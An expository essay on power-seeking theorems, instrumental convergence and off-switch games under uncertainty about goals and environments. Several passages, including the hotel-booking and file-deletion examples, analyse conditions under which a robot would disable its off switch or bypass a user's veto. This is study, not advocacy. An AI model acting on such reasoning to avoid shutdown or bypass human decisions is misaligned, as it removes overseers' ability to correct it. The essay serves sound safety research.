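When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Every state then has the same average reward, so all policies are equally good until evidence arrives. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that will never learn more expects 1/2 per step in room 0, which it can never leave, and also 1/2 in room 3, from which it can reach room 4. Room 3's POWER is 2/3 because it includes another 1/6 for learning the rewards in time to choose the better room. An agent that won't learn the rewards benefits from access to an extra room only if that room has a higher average reward than the others.

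Averaging in this way doesn't work for unknown dynamics. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 only if two parcels both reach the workshop, and it must choose how to send both before it learns anything. Sending both through the red door is worth 1/2, but in the average MDP the door behaves like the turntable, so the same plan is worth only 1/4. If a courier could deliver both with probability 0.4, a planner using the average MDP would wrongly choose the courier. The value of a plan is linear in the rewards but not in the dynamics, because a plan of several steps multiplies transition probabilities.

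### Turning an unknown goal into an unknown environment

We can still describe any unknown reward function as an unknown environment, by paying the agent in tokens. Let each state include a token k that shows the reward the agent has just earned, so that s becomes (s, k). The agent now has a known goal, because the reward for (s, k) is always k. But it doesn't know which token each place gives out. If P gives the known dynamics and R is one candidate for the original reward function, the matching candidate for the new dynamics is

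T_R(s′, k′ | s, k, a) = P(s′|s,a) if k′ = R(s′), and 0 otherwise.

A prior over reward functions can be rewritten as a prior over dynamics without changing any plan's expected return. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether it wants the red room or the blue room can be described as an agent that wants tokens but doesn't know which room gives them out.

Game theorists use a similar device called the Harsanyi transformation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies it to a robot that doesn't know how much utility an action will produce. The transformation adds an imaginary player, Nature, who first picks the utility at random, with probabilities that the other players know.

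We must also specify when the agent sees the tokens. If it sees them only at the end, it can't use them to guide its choices, so it should maximise the average reward. It could instead learn every reward before it chooses, as in the interpretation of POWER above. If it sees each token as it earns it, it may have reason to explore, like the robot with the new route.

The reverse translation, from an unknown environment to an unknown goal, doesn't always work. It works for the robot's two floor plans because we can call the rooms "the red-door room" and "the blue-door room". The robot then knows where the ramp and both doors lead, and is unsure only which room is worth 1. But if the blue door were bricked up under plan B, the robot could reach different places under the two plans, and no renaming would make their dynamics the same. Tokens therefore produce only a special kind of unknown environment,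 in which the agent knows how its actions affect where it goes but not what it will receive there.

This limits what we can learn about unknown dynamics from option-counting arguments. Those arguments treat all assignments of rewards to states alike. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it prefers the cherry to the apple or vice versa, so swapping their values is natural. In the token version, the swap exchanges the rewards at two places.

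Swapping the results of actions is usually much less plausible. A random change to the wiring of a working radio is more likely to break it than to improve the sound, even though for every world in which the change breaks the radio, we can imagine another in which it improves the sound. Evidence also breaks such symmetries. Once the robot has watched a trolley go through the red door and arrive in the workshop, it can no longer treat the two doors alike.

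Goals aren't perfectly symmetric either. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir propose a prior that relates the rewards of neighbouring states. For example, a locked door no longer matters to a player who already has the treasure. But an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's goals can still make predictions about it, whereas an agent with no idea what its actions do can hardly plan at all.

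### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

Economists studied the value of options to someone unsure of their goal well before this question came up in AI. Koopmans, discussing economic planning, described a decision-maker who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". A planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner knew what people would want. He had tried to formalise the idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preferences* (1964), but admitted that he hadn't got very far.

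Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave it a precise form. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and an item from that menu later. Let p(t) be the probability of having taste t when the time comes, and let u_t(x) be the utility of item x to someone with that taste. The value of menu M is

U(M) = Σ p(t) max_{x in M} u_t(x).

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and will get a value of 1 from the dish they want and 0 from the other. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 0.5, and a menu with both is worth 1. A diner who already knew they would want fish would value the fish-only menu as much as the one with both.

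Kreps proved a converse: a person chooses menus as though they were unsure of their future tastes if two conditions hold. The person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and items that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu gains other items. The value of a menu is then the value of its best item, averaged over possible tastes. The formula behind POWER is similar, with visit distributions in place of items and reward functions in place of tastes.

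But the same preferences could come from uncertainty about the world. A traveller who packs both sunglasses and an umbrella may have settled tastes but not know what the weather will be. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) notes that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies.

The formula also can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Suppose another diner has a 1/4 chance of wanting fish, worth 2 in that case, and a 3/4 chance of wanting steak, worth 2/3 in that case. This diner also values each one-dish menu at 0.5 and the menu with both at 1. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, addresses the problem by letting people's choices between menus depend on observable facts about the world. Dekel and colleagues widen the range of choices, which determines the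 set of possible future tastes. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the desserts.

We therefore can't tell from an agent's preference for larger menus whether it is unsure of its goal or of its environment. Either way, the agent must expect to learn something before it picks an item. If the diner still couldn't tell at the table which dish they wanted, the menu with both would also be worth only 0.5.

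### Accepting the off switch

According to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown because it removes every other option. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent unsure of its goal may choose to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how much she would benefit from the action it is considering. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

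*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, and thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for Alice to decide, she will approve the booking 60% of the time, and her average utility when she approves is 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

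The robot's incentive to wait is 8, the difference between 18 and 10. If Alice always chooses what is best for her, and U is her utility from the action, the incentive is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is an average of maxima minus a maximum of averages, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

The robot leaves the switch alone because Alice will press it only when going ahead would be worse for her than stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with lightning, which would switch the robot off whether or not the hotel was a good idea. If lightning struck 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot should book at once. A robot that is certain what Alice wants also has nothing to learn from her, so it should override her if it thinks she might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem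 as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

We could equally describe this robot as unsure of its environment, because its ultimate goal is always to benefit Alice, and what she likes is a fact about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that even a robot with perfect knowledge of her preferences might make a disastrous choice if she knew something about the world that it didn't. For example, the robot may know that Alice hates noise but not that builders are working next door to the hotel. In both cases, the robot has a reason to let her stop it because her decision gives it information about its own payoff. If the robot only wanted to fill hotels, her dislike of noise would be no reason to let her stop it, however unsure it was about which hotels had rooms.

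The result also depends on Alice being the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch and then learn her exact preferences from her old hotel reviews, it could still earn 18. It would then have no reason to keep the switch, and if waiting for Alice caused any delay, it would have a reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible.

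Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the incentive. Suppose the robot thinks Alice's utility from the hotel lies between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The robot should therefore book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers has to do what Alice decides and can't hear her answer and then ignore it. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book no matter what she answered.

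Neth accepts that it can be rational for a robot to book the hotel if it has good reason to think Alice has misspoken, but points out that the robot's prior then matters. The off-switch game seemed attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

### When the human doesn't see everything

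Alice always knew whether the hotel was good for her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when the human and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. In one example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. These are the payoffs from running it:

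| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant and the user share a goal and know the payoffs, so they are unsure only of the environment. If the assistant always asks, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even with a perfectly rational user and a shared goal, the assistant should sometimes bypass the off switch.

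Garber and colleagues prove that the side with strictly better information can make the decision alone. The assistant can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, and it never needs to defer if the user knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't.

Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. Another version of the example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

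| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the user should approve only on 2.0. Their average payoff is then 1. If the user sees the whole number, always asking raises the average to 7/6. The average rises to 4/3 if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which the user then refuses only on 1.0. The user's better information is most useful when the user can also infer from a request that the code is type B.

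Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the user a short message before it acts, can also make it defer less. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it can always defer without reducing the payoff.

Other proposals try to make an agent accept shutdown by designing its preferences directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions to guarantee this in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with no preference between longer and shorter trajectories. Such an agent could accept shutdown even if it were certain of its goal.

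## Do option-counting theorems still hold when each plan yields a lottery?

Thornley's agent avoids the option-counting argument because it has no preference between longer and shorter trajectories. An agent with ordinary preferences can't avoid it that way. But if the agent is unsure of its environment, it can usually choose only between lotteries, while the counts so far have mostly compared outcomes an agent can bring about for certain.

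### From outcomes to lotteries

Turner later noticed that his theorems do not depend on MDPs. They apply to any agent that chooses from finite sets of lotteries by maximising expected utility. The visit distributions in the original theorems are a special case, because multiplying one by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1, which turns it into a lottery over states.

A Bayes-adaptive agent also fits this description. Let b(w) be its probability for world w, and let p_w(o|π) be the probability that plan π leads to outcome o in that world. The plan may include learning, such as "listen, then take the noisier door". From the agent's point of view, the plan yields the lottery

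p(o|π) = Σ b(w) p_w(o|π),

and its expected utility is Σ p(o|π) u(o). With finitely many worlds, actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many such plans (leaving aside plans that randomise). The averaging combines ignorance and chance into a single probability, so the theorems give the same result for both.

They do require a symmetry, however. Let A be the lotteries available after one action and B those available after another. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of outcomes turns every lottery in A into one in B. Take any utility function u for which the best lottery in A beats the best in B, and let u′ be the function that results from swapping the same pairs in u. Then

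best of B under u′ ≥ best of A under u > best of B under u ≥ best of A under u′.

The first step holds because B contains the swapped version of A's best lottery, which is worth as much under u′ as the original was under u. The last step holds for the same reason in reverse. So every utility function that favours A has a counterpart of its own that favours B, and in every orbit at least as many functions favour B as favour A. (If the agent has other actions too, it is enough that the swap also leaves its whole set of lotteries unchanged.)

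Option-counting theorems can still hold when outcomes are uncertain, but the probabilities in the lotteries being compared have to match. One reader gave Turner an example in which one action turns on an orange or purple light with equal probability, while another turns on a red, green or blue light with equal probability. Turner agreed that the theorems don't apply here, because relabelling the outcomes can't turn a lottery with two equally likely outcomes into one with three.

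The argument also covers some agents that don't maximise, such as one that picks at random among all lotteries whose expected utility is above some threshold. It does not cover Thompson sampling, because a Thompson sampler chooses a plan based on how well each one does in a single sampled world, not on its average across worlds.

### A certain outcome against an uncertain choice

In the Pac-Man example, the player dies if he goes left, and if he goes right he can choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose he no longer knows which of two passages on the right leads to which fruit, but a sign labels them correctly with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. Whichever fruit he aims for, he gets it with probability q and the other one otherwise. If q is 1, he knows the layout, and if q is 1/2, the sign is useless.

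Let the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple be independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Going right is worth q times the better fruit plus 1 − q times the worse one. Because the utility of death is uniform, the chance that it falls below any value between 0 and 1 is that value itself. The chance that going right is better is therefore the expected worth of going right:

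q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3.

Going right is best for two thirds of goals if the player knows the layout, 60% if the sign is 80% accurate, and half if the player knows nothing.

With more fruits on the right, knowledge matters even more. Suppose there are n of them, and the player gets the one he aims for with probability q and otherwise gets one of the rest at random. The best of n uniform draws has a mean of n/(n + 1), and the average of the other draws has a mean of exactly half that. The chance that going right is better is therefore

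n/(n + 1) × (1 + q)/2.

| Fruits on the right | Knows every passage | Right passage 80% of the time | Cannot tell passages apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 50% |

The factor (1 + q)/2 does not depend on n. If the player finds the right passage 80% of the time, adding fruits can't raise the share of goals that favour going right to 90%. If he can't tell the passages apart, the share stays at one half however many fruits there are. Turner has argued that almost every variant of a goal favours staying alive because the living can do vastly more things than the dead, but that follows only if the agent knows how to do those things.

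The 90% limit depends on the assumption that a mistake leads to an unrelated outcome. If the player who missed the best apple usually got one nearly as good, he would lose much less.

### When the guarantee fails

The uniform distribution is only one way of weighting goals. The theorems are stronger, guaranteeing that within every orbit at least as many utility functions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. That guarantee fails in the Pac-Man example for every q below 1, for instance when the utilities are 1, m and 0, with m greater than q. Here are the six ways of assigning these utilities when q is 0.8 and m is 0.9.

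| Death | Cherry | Apple | Worth of going right | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | Left |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | Left |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | Right |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | Right |

The player goes left in four of the six rows. In the third and fourth rows, he likes one of the fruits best but still goes left, because death is almost as good and he can be sure of getting it. If m were below q, he would go right in those two rows, and so in four of the six.

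Rescaling any three utilities so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0 doesn't change the player's choice. If the utilities are independent uniform draws, the middle one is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A share q of orbits therefore favours going right by four to two, and the remaining 1 − q favours going left by four to two, so the average share favouring right is again (1 + q)/3.

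Turner and colleagues left the case where sets of futures are only "almost similar" to later work. Turner then sketched an argument that this case should cause little trouble. If rewards are uniform, the chance that an action is optimal should change smoothly as the available lotteries change, so most orbits should still agree when the symmetry nearly holds. That is true in this example, where 99% of orbits still favour going right when q is 0.99. But there are exceptions whenever the player is even slightly unsure.

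They are the goals for which the certain outcome is nearly as good as the best one. Thorstad objects that counting permutations is "motivationally inert", because an agent maximises its own utility function, not permuted versions of it. Here, an observer who knows the player's goal doesn't need to count permutations. A player who ranks death in the middle goes right if q is greater than m and left if q is less than m.

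The guarantee holds again if going left is just as uncertain. Suppose there are two game-over screens, and a player who goes left sees the first with probability q and the second otherwise. Swapping the first screen with the cherry and the second with the apple turns this lottery into the one he gets by aiming for the cherry. So in every orbit, at least as many functions favour going right as going left. With four different utilities there are 24 assignments, and, leaving ties aside, between 12 and 16 of them favour going right. For example, 16 assignments favour going right when the utilities are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and q is 0.8.

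The guarantee therefore still holds if uncertainty affects both sides equally. However, the second screen helps only if it differs in value from the first under some of the player's possible goals. If it doesn't, the outcome of going left is effectively certain again. Shutdown may be similar, since an agent can be very unsure what it would achieve by continuing and still know what happens if it stops, and the same is true of many goals about the outside world.

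### Blind commitment against waiting

Uncertainty about the dynamics can also strengthen the tendency to keep options open. In the waiting problem, the agent can take x or y now, or give up c to learn which of two equally likely worlds it is in and then choose. Action x leads to outcome o₁ in the first world and o₂ in the second, and y does the reverse. The utilities u₁ and u₂ are again independent uniform draws.

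Taking either action now gives each outcome half the time, so it is worth (u₁ + u₂)/2. Waiting is worth the higher of the two utilities minus c. Waiting is therefore better if the utilities differ by more than 2c, which has probability

(1 − 2c)².

When c is 0.1, waiting is better for 64% of goals. For an agent that knows its world, waiting isn't better for any goal, because the agent can get the better outcome immediately.

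If waiting provides only a signal of accuracy q, the utilities must differ by more than 2c/(2q − 1) for waiting to be better. With an accuracy of 0.8 and the same c, waiting is better for 4/9 of goals. But this share grows with the number of possible outcomes. If there are many outcomes and acting blindly gives each with equal probability, the best outcome is almost certainly worth close to 1 and the average about 1/2. Waiting to learn how to get the best outcome is then better for nearly every goal, as long as c is below one half. The share of goals for which waiting is better is still zero if the agent already knows how to get the best outcome.

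If waiting has no penalty, the lottery theorem gives part of this result directly. An agent that acts now has only one lottery, with an even chance of each outcome. An agent that waits still has that lottery and can also guarantee either outcome. Its options include those of the agent that acts now, without any swapping of outcomes, so waiting is at least as good for every goal.

Once waiting carries a penalty, the theorem no longer applies, because relabelling the outcomes can't remove the penalty. Counting permutations wouldn't help either. Swapping u₁ and u₂ doesn't change the size of the difference between them, so the same choice is optimal for both members of an orbit. That choice depends on how much better one outcome is for the agent than the other.

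Ignorance limits the agent differently in the Pac-Man and waiting examples. Pac-Man can't reliably use the options on the right, but he can still go left. In the waiting problem, the agent can't reliably get what it wants by acting now, but it can if it waits.

### States or histories

Tarsney describes the convergence claim as one about agents with most possible final goals. The strength of the tendency therefore depends on which goals we count as possible. Turner compared three kinds in a single environment, namely goals about the state of the world, about everything the agent observes, and about everything it observes and does.

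The agent sees an image of four pixels, each black or white. At each of 50 steps it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later changes the image. The table compares dying with surviving, where the agent flips the second pixel on its first move.

| What the goal depends on | Futures after dying | Futures after surviving | Share of each orbit that favours surviving |
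|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| Everything observed | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Everything observed and done | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Same as the share that favours dying |

(Turner counts 16 final images after surviving. But the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so only half of the 16 can appear after a fixed number of steps.)

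Turner calls the tendency to favour survival moderate for goals about the final image and strong for goals about whole sequences of observations. The first case assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future in which the last image never changes, so only that image matters. The tendency is much stronger in the second case because there are far more ways of getting to an image than there are images.

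In the third case the tendency disappears. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to "flip" at every step, even though its choices have no effect, and a goal about the agent's own actions can reward those choices. For example, it could reward the agent for choosing the third pixel on its fifth move, which the agent can do dead or alive. The two first moves lead to equally many complete histories, so we can swap all the histories after one move with all those after the other. Every goal that favours surviving therefore has a counterpart that favours dying, and vice versa. Turner says that optimal behaviour for a random goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

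Turner concludes from the difference between the first two cases that a random utility function over observations might be far more dangerous in AIXI than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner. AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts out uncertain about which environment it is in and plans over a mixture of all computable environments.

The counts in the table apply only if the agent knows which move is fatal. Suppose instead that it thinks the fatal move is equally likely to be flipping the first pixel or flipping the second. Swapping those two pixels in every image turns the lotteries after one move into the lotteries after the other. Neither move has an advantage, even though an agent that survives has as many futures as before. AIXI would have to learn how to stay alive before the strong tendency could affect its actions.

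Turner's comparison is for deterministic environments. He doubted that randomness would create any interesting tendency for goals defined over the full history of observations and actions. But he said that whether the theorems apply depends on the details of the randomness, and he did not pursue the question.

A small example supports his guess. An agent first decides whether to toss a fair coin, sees the result if it does, and then raises its left or right hand. There are four possible histories with a toss and two without. A goal gives each history an independent utility drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. An agent that doesn't toss gets the higher of two utilities. An agent that tosses also gets the higher of two, but the coin determines which two, so its expected utility is the average of two such maxima. Averaged over goals, both choices have an expected utility of 2/3, but not tossing is best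 for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%, which is a slight tendency against tossing.

The coin could equally be an unknown fact that the agent can look up. Goals like these give the agent almost no reason to learn. Once it has seen heads, it can choose only between the two histories that contain heads, and their utilities are unrelated to those of the other histories. Information is useful in the waiting problem because the agent wants the same outcome in both worlds and needs to know how to get it.

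### The unrolling objection

One reader thought that this sensitivity to the choice of goals undermined the theory of POWER. He modeled a sales chatbot, defining the state as all the text that the chatbot and its customer have written so far. The chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer has closed the browser window, so every state leads to equally many later ones. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed and saw no convergent goals in that model.

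The reader then extended the example to any environment. Suppose an MDP gives the agent the same number of actions in every state, and we add a log that records each action but affects nothing else. Different action sequences now always lead to different states, so the MDP becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With independent rewards, all states again have the same POWER. The reader thought it absurd that adding such a log could remove an agent's reason to avoid shutdown.

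For example, room 0 in the earlier building had a POWER of 1/2, and room 3 had a POWER of 2/3. The agent can't leave room 0, but suppose the room has two buttons that do nothing. With the log, "room 0 after pressing the first button" and "room 0 after pressing the second" are different states, each with its own reward. If the agent has one move left, it can choose between two rewards in either room, so both rooms have a POWER of 2/3.

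Turner accepted the mathematics and agreed that most goals over the enlarged states favour no particular action. But the original goals, carried over to the new model, ignore the log and favour the same actions as before. The log changes which goals we count without changing what an agent with a given goal should do. Turner added that the log is odd because, unlike a security camera in the same room, it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up.

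The reader answered that many environments already contain such a log. If an environment's laws are deterministic and reversible, and different actions always have different effects, one can work out everything the agent has done from the present state. Turner later made much the same point in his pixel-flipping comparison, saying that if the agent can see the full state of such an environment, random goals over states behave like goals over everything the agent observes and does.

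Turner's reply to the objection still seems right, but accepting it means conceding that the structure of the environment determines how strong the tendency is only once we specify which differences between states a goal may depend on.

Giving simpler goals more weight can weaken the option-counting argument as well as the objection to it, even though the weighting makes sense because people rarely want anything that depends on a complete record of an agent's actions. In a separate discussion, one of Turner's readers suggested that every goal that doesn't favour power has N variants that do, each only slightly more complex. Another pointed out that specifying one of N variants takes about log₂ N extra bits. A simplicity prior halves a goal's weight with each extra bit, so each variant has about 1/N of the original's weight, and all N together have about as much weight as the original alone.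 The first reader withdrew the claim. Counting permutations therefore can't establish that most simple goals favour power, though this doesn't prove that they are neutral about it.

### Rewards on hyperstates

The Bayes-adaptive MDP is itself an MDP with known dynamics, so the original theorems apply to it directly where the required symmetries hold. Ignorance still makes a difference, because the theorems then permute rewards over hyperstates, so they count goals that value the same room differently depending on what the agent believes when it gets there. An agent that keeps a count of every transition it has seen never returns to the same hyperstate, so its beliefs also work rather like the reader's log.

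The waiting problem with no penalty for waiting shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent that acts immediately learns which world it is in from the outcome, then presses one of two buttons, which by then have no effect. An agent that waits learns which world it is in first, then uses the same two buttons to choose between x and y. The table gives the share of goals for which waiting is strictly better than taking either action immediately, when each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

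| What the goal depends on | Agent knows its world | Agent is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 0 | 1 |
| The outcome and the agent's final belief | 0 | 1/2 |
| The complete history | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, an unsure agent benefits from waiting unless it values the two outcomes exactly equally. In the second row, o₁ has one utility when the agent knows it is in the first world and a separate utility when it knows it is in the second. For half of these goals, the same action is best in both worlds, so the agent can take it at once and gains nothing from what it would learn by waiting.

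In the third row, where rewards can depend on the whole history, taking x, taking y and waiting each lead to their own set of histories, and the three sets have the same structure. Each first move is therefore best for a third of goals, whether or not the agent knows its world. Ignorance doesn't change how often waiting is best, but only because, for most of the goals counted, nothing the agent learns helps it achieve them.

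The first row applies to the delivery robot. Its goal is to have parcels in the workshop, and its beliefs about the floor plan matter only because they affect which door it chooses. To work out what most such robots would do, we should permute the values of the rooms and leave beliefs out of the goal.

Some agents do have rewards that depend on their beliefs. For example, *EUBRL* rewards agents for taking actions they know little about. The designers of such agents chose that reward to encourage exploration, so it would be a mistake to predict the agents' behaviour by treating the value of each belief as a random draw.

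## If nothing is known about an agent's goals, does chance draw it towards power or away from it?

Counting permutations gives no guarantee when one action has a certain outcome and the alternatives are uncertain. Gallow and Tarsney build chance into their models. Gallow asks which acts an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random, while Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries an agent can reach.

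### Random desires

Gallow assigns every complete history h a number D(h) that measures how well h satisfies the agent's desires. An observer who knows nothing about those desires treats each number as a random draw. The draws are independent and have the same mean μ, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above μ as below it. For some results, Gallow also assumes that the draws all follow the same normal distribution.

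P_A(h), the probability that history h results from act A, represents the agent's own uncertainty. The expected utility of A is Σ P_A(h) D(h).

If there are only two acts, each is better than the other with probability one half, however uncertain they are. This is because reflecting every desire around the mean, so that μ + x becomes μ − x, produces desires that are exactly as likely as the originals and reverses the agent's preference between the two acts.

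With three or more acts, chance starts to matter. If σ is the standard deviation of a single desire, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

σ √(Σ P_A(h)²).

If the utility of each history is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has standard deviation σ when its result is certain and σ/√k when it could lead to any of k histories with equal probability. An average of many independent draws is usually close to the mean, so a very uncertain act is less likely to be the best or worst of several. Three acts that lead to one, two and four equally likely histories are best for about 38%, 33% and 29% of desires, the same percentages that Gallow gives in an illustration. He calls this a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. The bias is modest, since he also proves that each of three acts is best at least 25% of the time.

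These results assume that no history can follow from more than one act, which is reasonable if the agent may care about how it acts as well as what happens. If acts can share outcomes, the bias can be absolute. Suppose that for each possible outcome, an agent has an act certain to produce it, and that it also has one act whose outcome is uncertain. The uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because its expected value is an average of theirs and so can't exceed the highest of them.

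Gallow's other main finding is a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He imagines a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes, the agent should take the first only if it likes that one best, so it waits under four fifths of the desires it could have. A similar argument gives a bias against letting one's desires be changed, because an agent whose desires change may not make the later choices it now wants.

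A bias towards more choices can favour risking death over staying safe. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the first round, it can stop or play once more. With normally distributed desires, playing at least once is best about 64% of the time, even though playing twice carries a 31% risk of death. This is because most of the agent's plans begin with playing, and because death is no worse on average than any other result in the model.

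Gallow therefore doubts that either bias amounts to a bias towards power. He points out that an agent that improves its own intelligence may not be able to foresee its later choices, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

### Which bias is stronger?

A reader objected to *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that Gallow had posted for comment. The reader argued that in a long enough game, most agents with random desires would gain technology and resources early because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are still equally likely to be preferred, and that two biases compete here, because more plans begin by gaining power but those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader answered that for almost all desires, the best plan could still begin with improving technology. The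 reader also suggested a version of the game with known dynamics and a fixed number of actions, in which neither bias applies but better technology makes each action more effective.

Where both biases apply, a simpler case shows that either can be the stronger. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe first move, followed by a choice among guaranteed outcomes, and an ambitious one, followed by a choice among more options. The table shows the share of normally distributed desires that favour the ambitious move.

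| Safe options | Ambitious options | Agent knows what every option does | Each ambitious option could have any of 25 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 54% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 2 | 190 | 99% | 50% |

In the first row, ignorance weakens the bias towards more choices but can't reverse it, because each ambitious option on its own has an even chance of being better than the safe one. In the second row, ignorance makes the agent favour the side with fewer options. The other side would need about 190 ambitious options to be equally attractive.

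Unknown dynamics therefore strengthen the bias against chance if the agent knows less about what it could do with power than about what it could do without it. If it is equally unsure about both, all the standard deviations shrink by the same factor and the shares don't change.

Uncertainty has a different effect if the agent will learn more before it chooses. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, whose effects depend on which of two equally likely worlds it is in. It can look to find out which world it is in before pressing. It has four plans if it looks and two if it doesn't, and every plan leaves the same amount to chance. If its desires are drawn from a normal distribution, looking is best in about 58% of cases. An agent that already knows its world has two plans whether or not it looks, so it has no bias towards looking. Uncertainty about the world therefore strengthens the bias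 towards more choices if the agent can resolve it before choosing, and weakens that bias otherwise.

Several readers of Gallow's draft objected to his assumption that desires for different histories are independent, since an agent would probably value similar histories similarly. For example, a robot wouldn't care which corridor a parcel travels down if every corridor leads to the workshop. Such correlation would greatly weaken the bias against chance. If the values of an option's 25 possible results had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of its expected utility would be 0.9σ instead of 0.2σ, and the agent would lose little by not knowing which result to expect.

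### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals. Every permutation of a utility function must be as likely as the original, every range of utility functions must have positive probability, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent.

His agents move through decision trees until they reach a final outcome. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, so each strategy gives a lottery over outcomes. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries available in situation t. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, L(t) includes every mixture of the lotteries in it.

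For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes this precise in four ways.

| Relation | Situation s gives more power than t if… | An agent with unknown goals is… |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(s) contains all of L(t) and more | more likely to choose s than t |
| Interiority | L(t) lies inside L(s), away from its boundary | certain to choose s |
| Permuted inclusion | L(s) contains a relabelled copy of L(t) and more | at least as likely to choose s as t |
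| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of L(t) lies inside L(s), away from its boundary | more likely to choose s than t |

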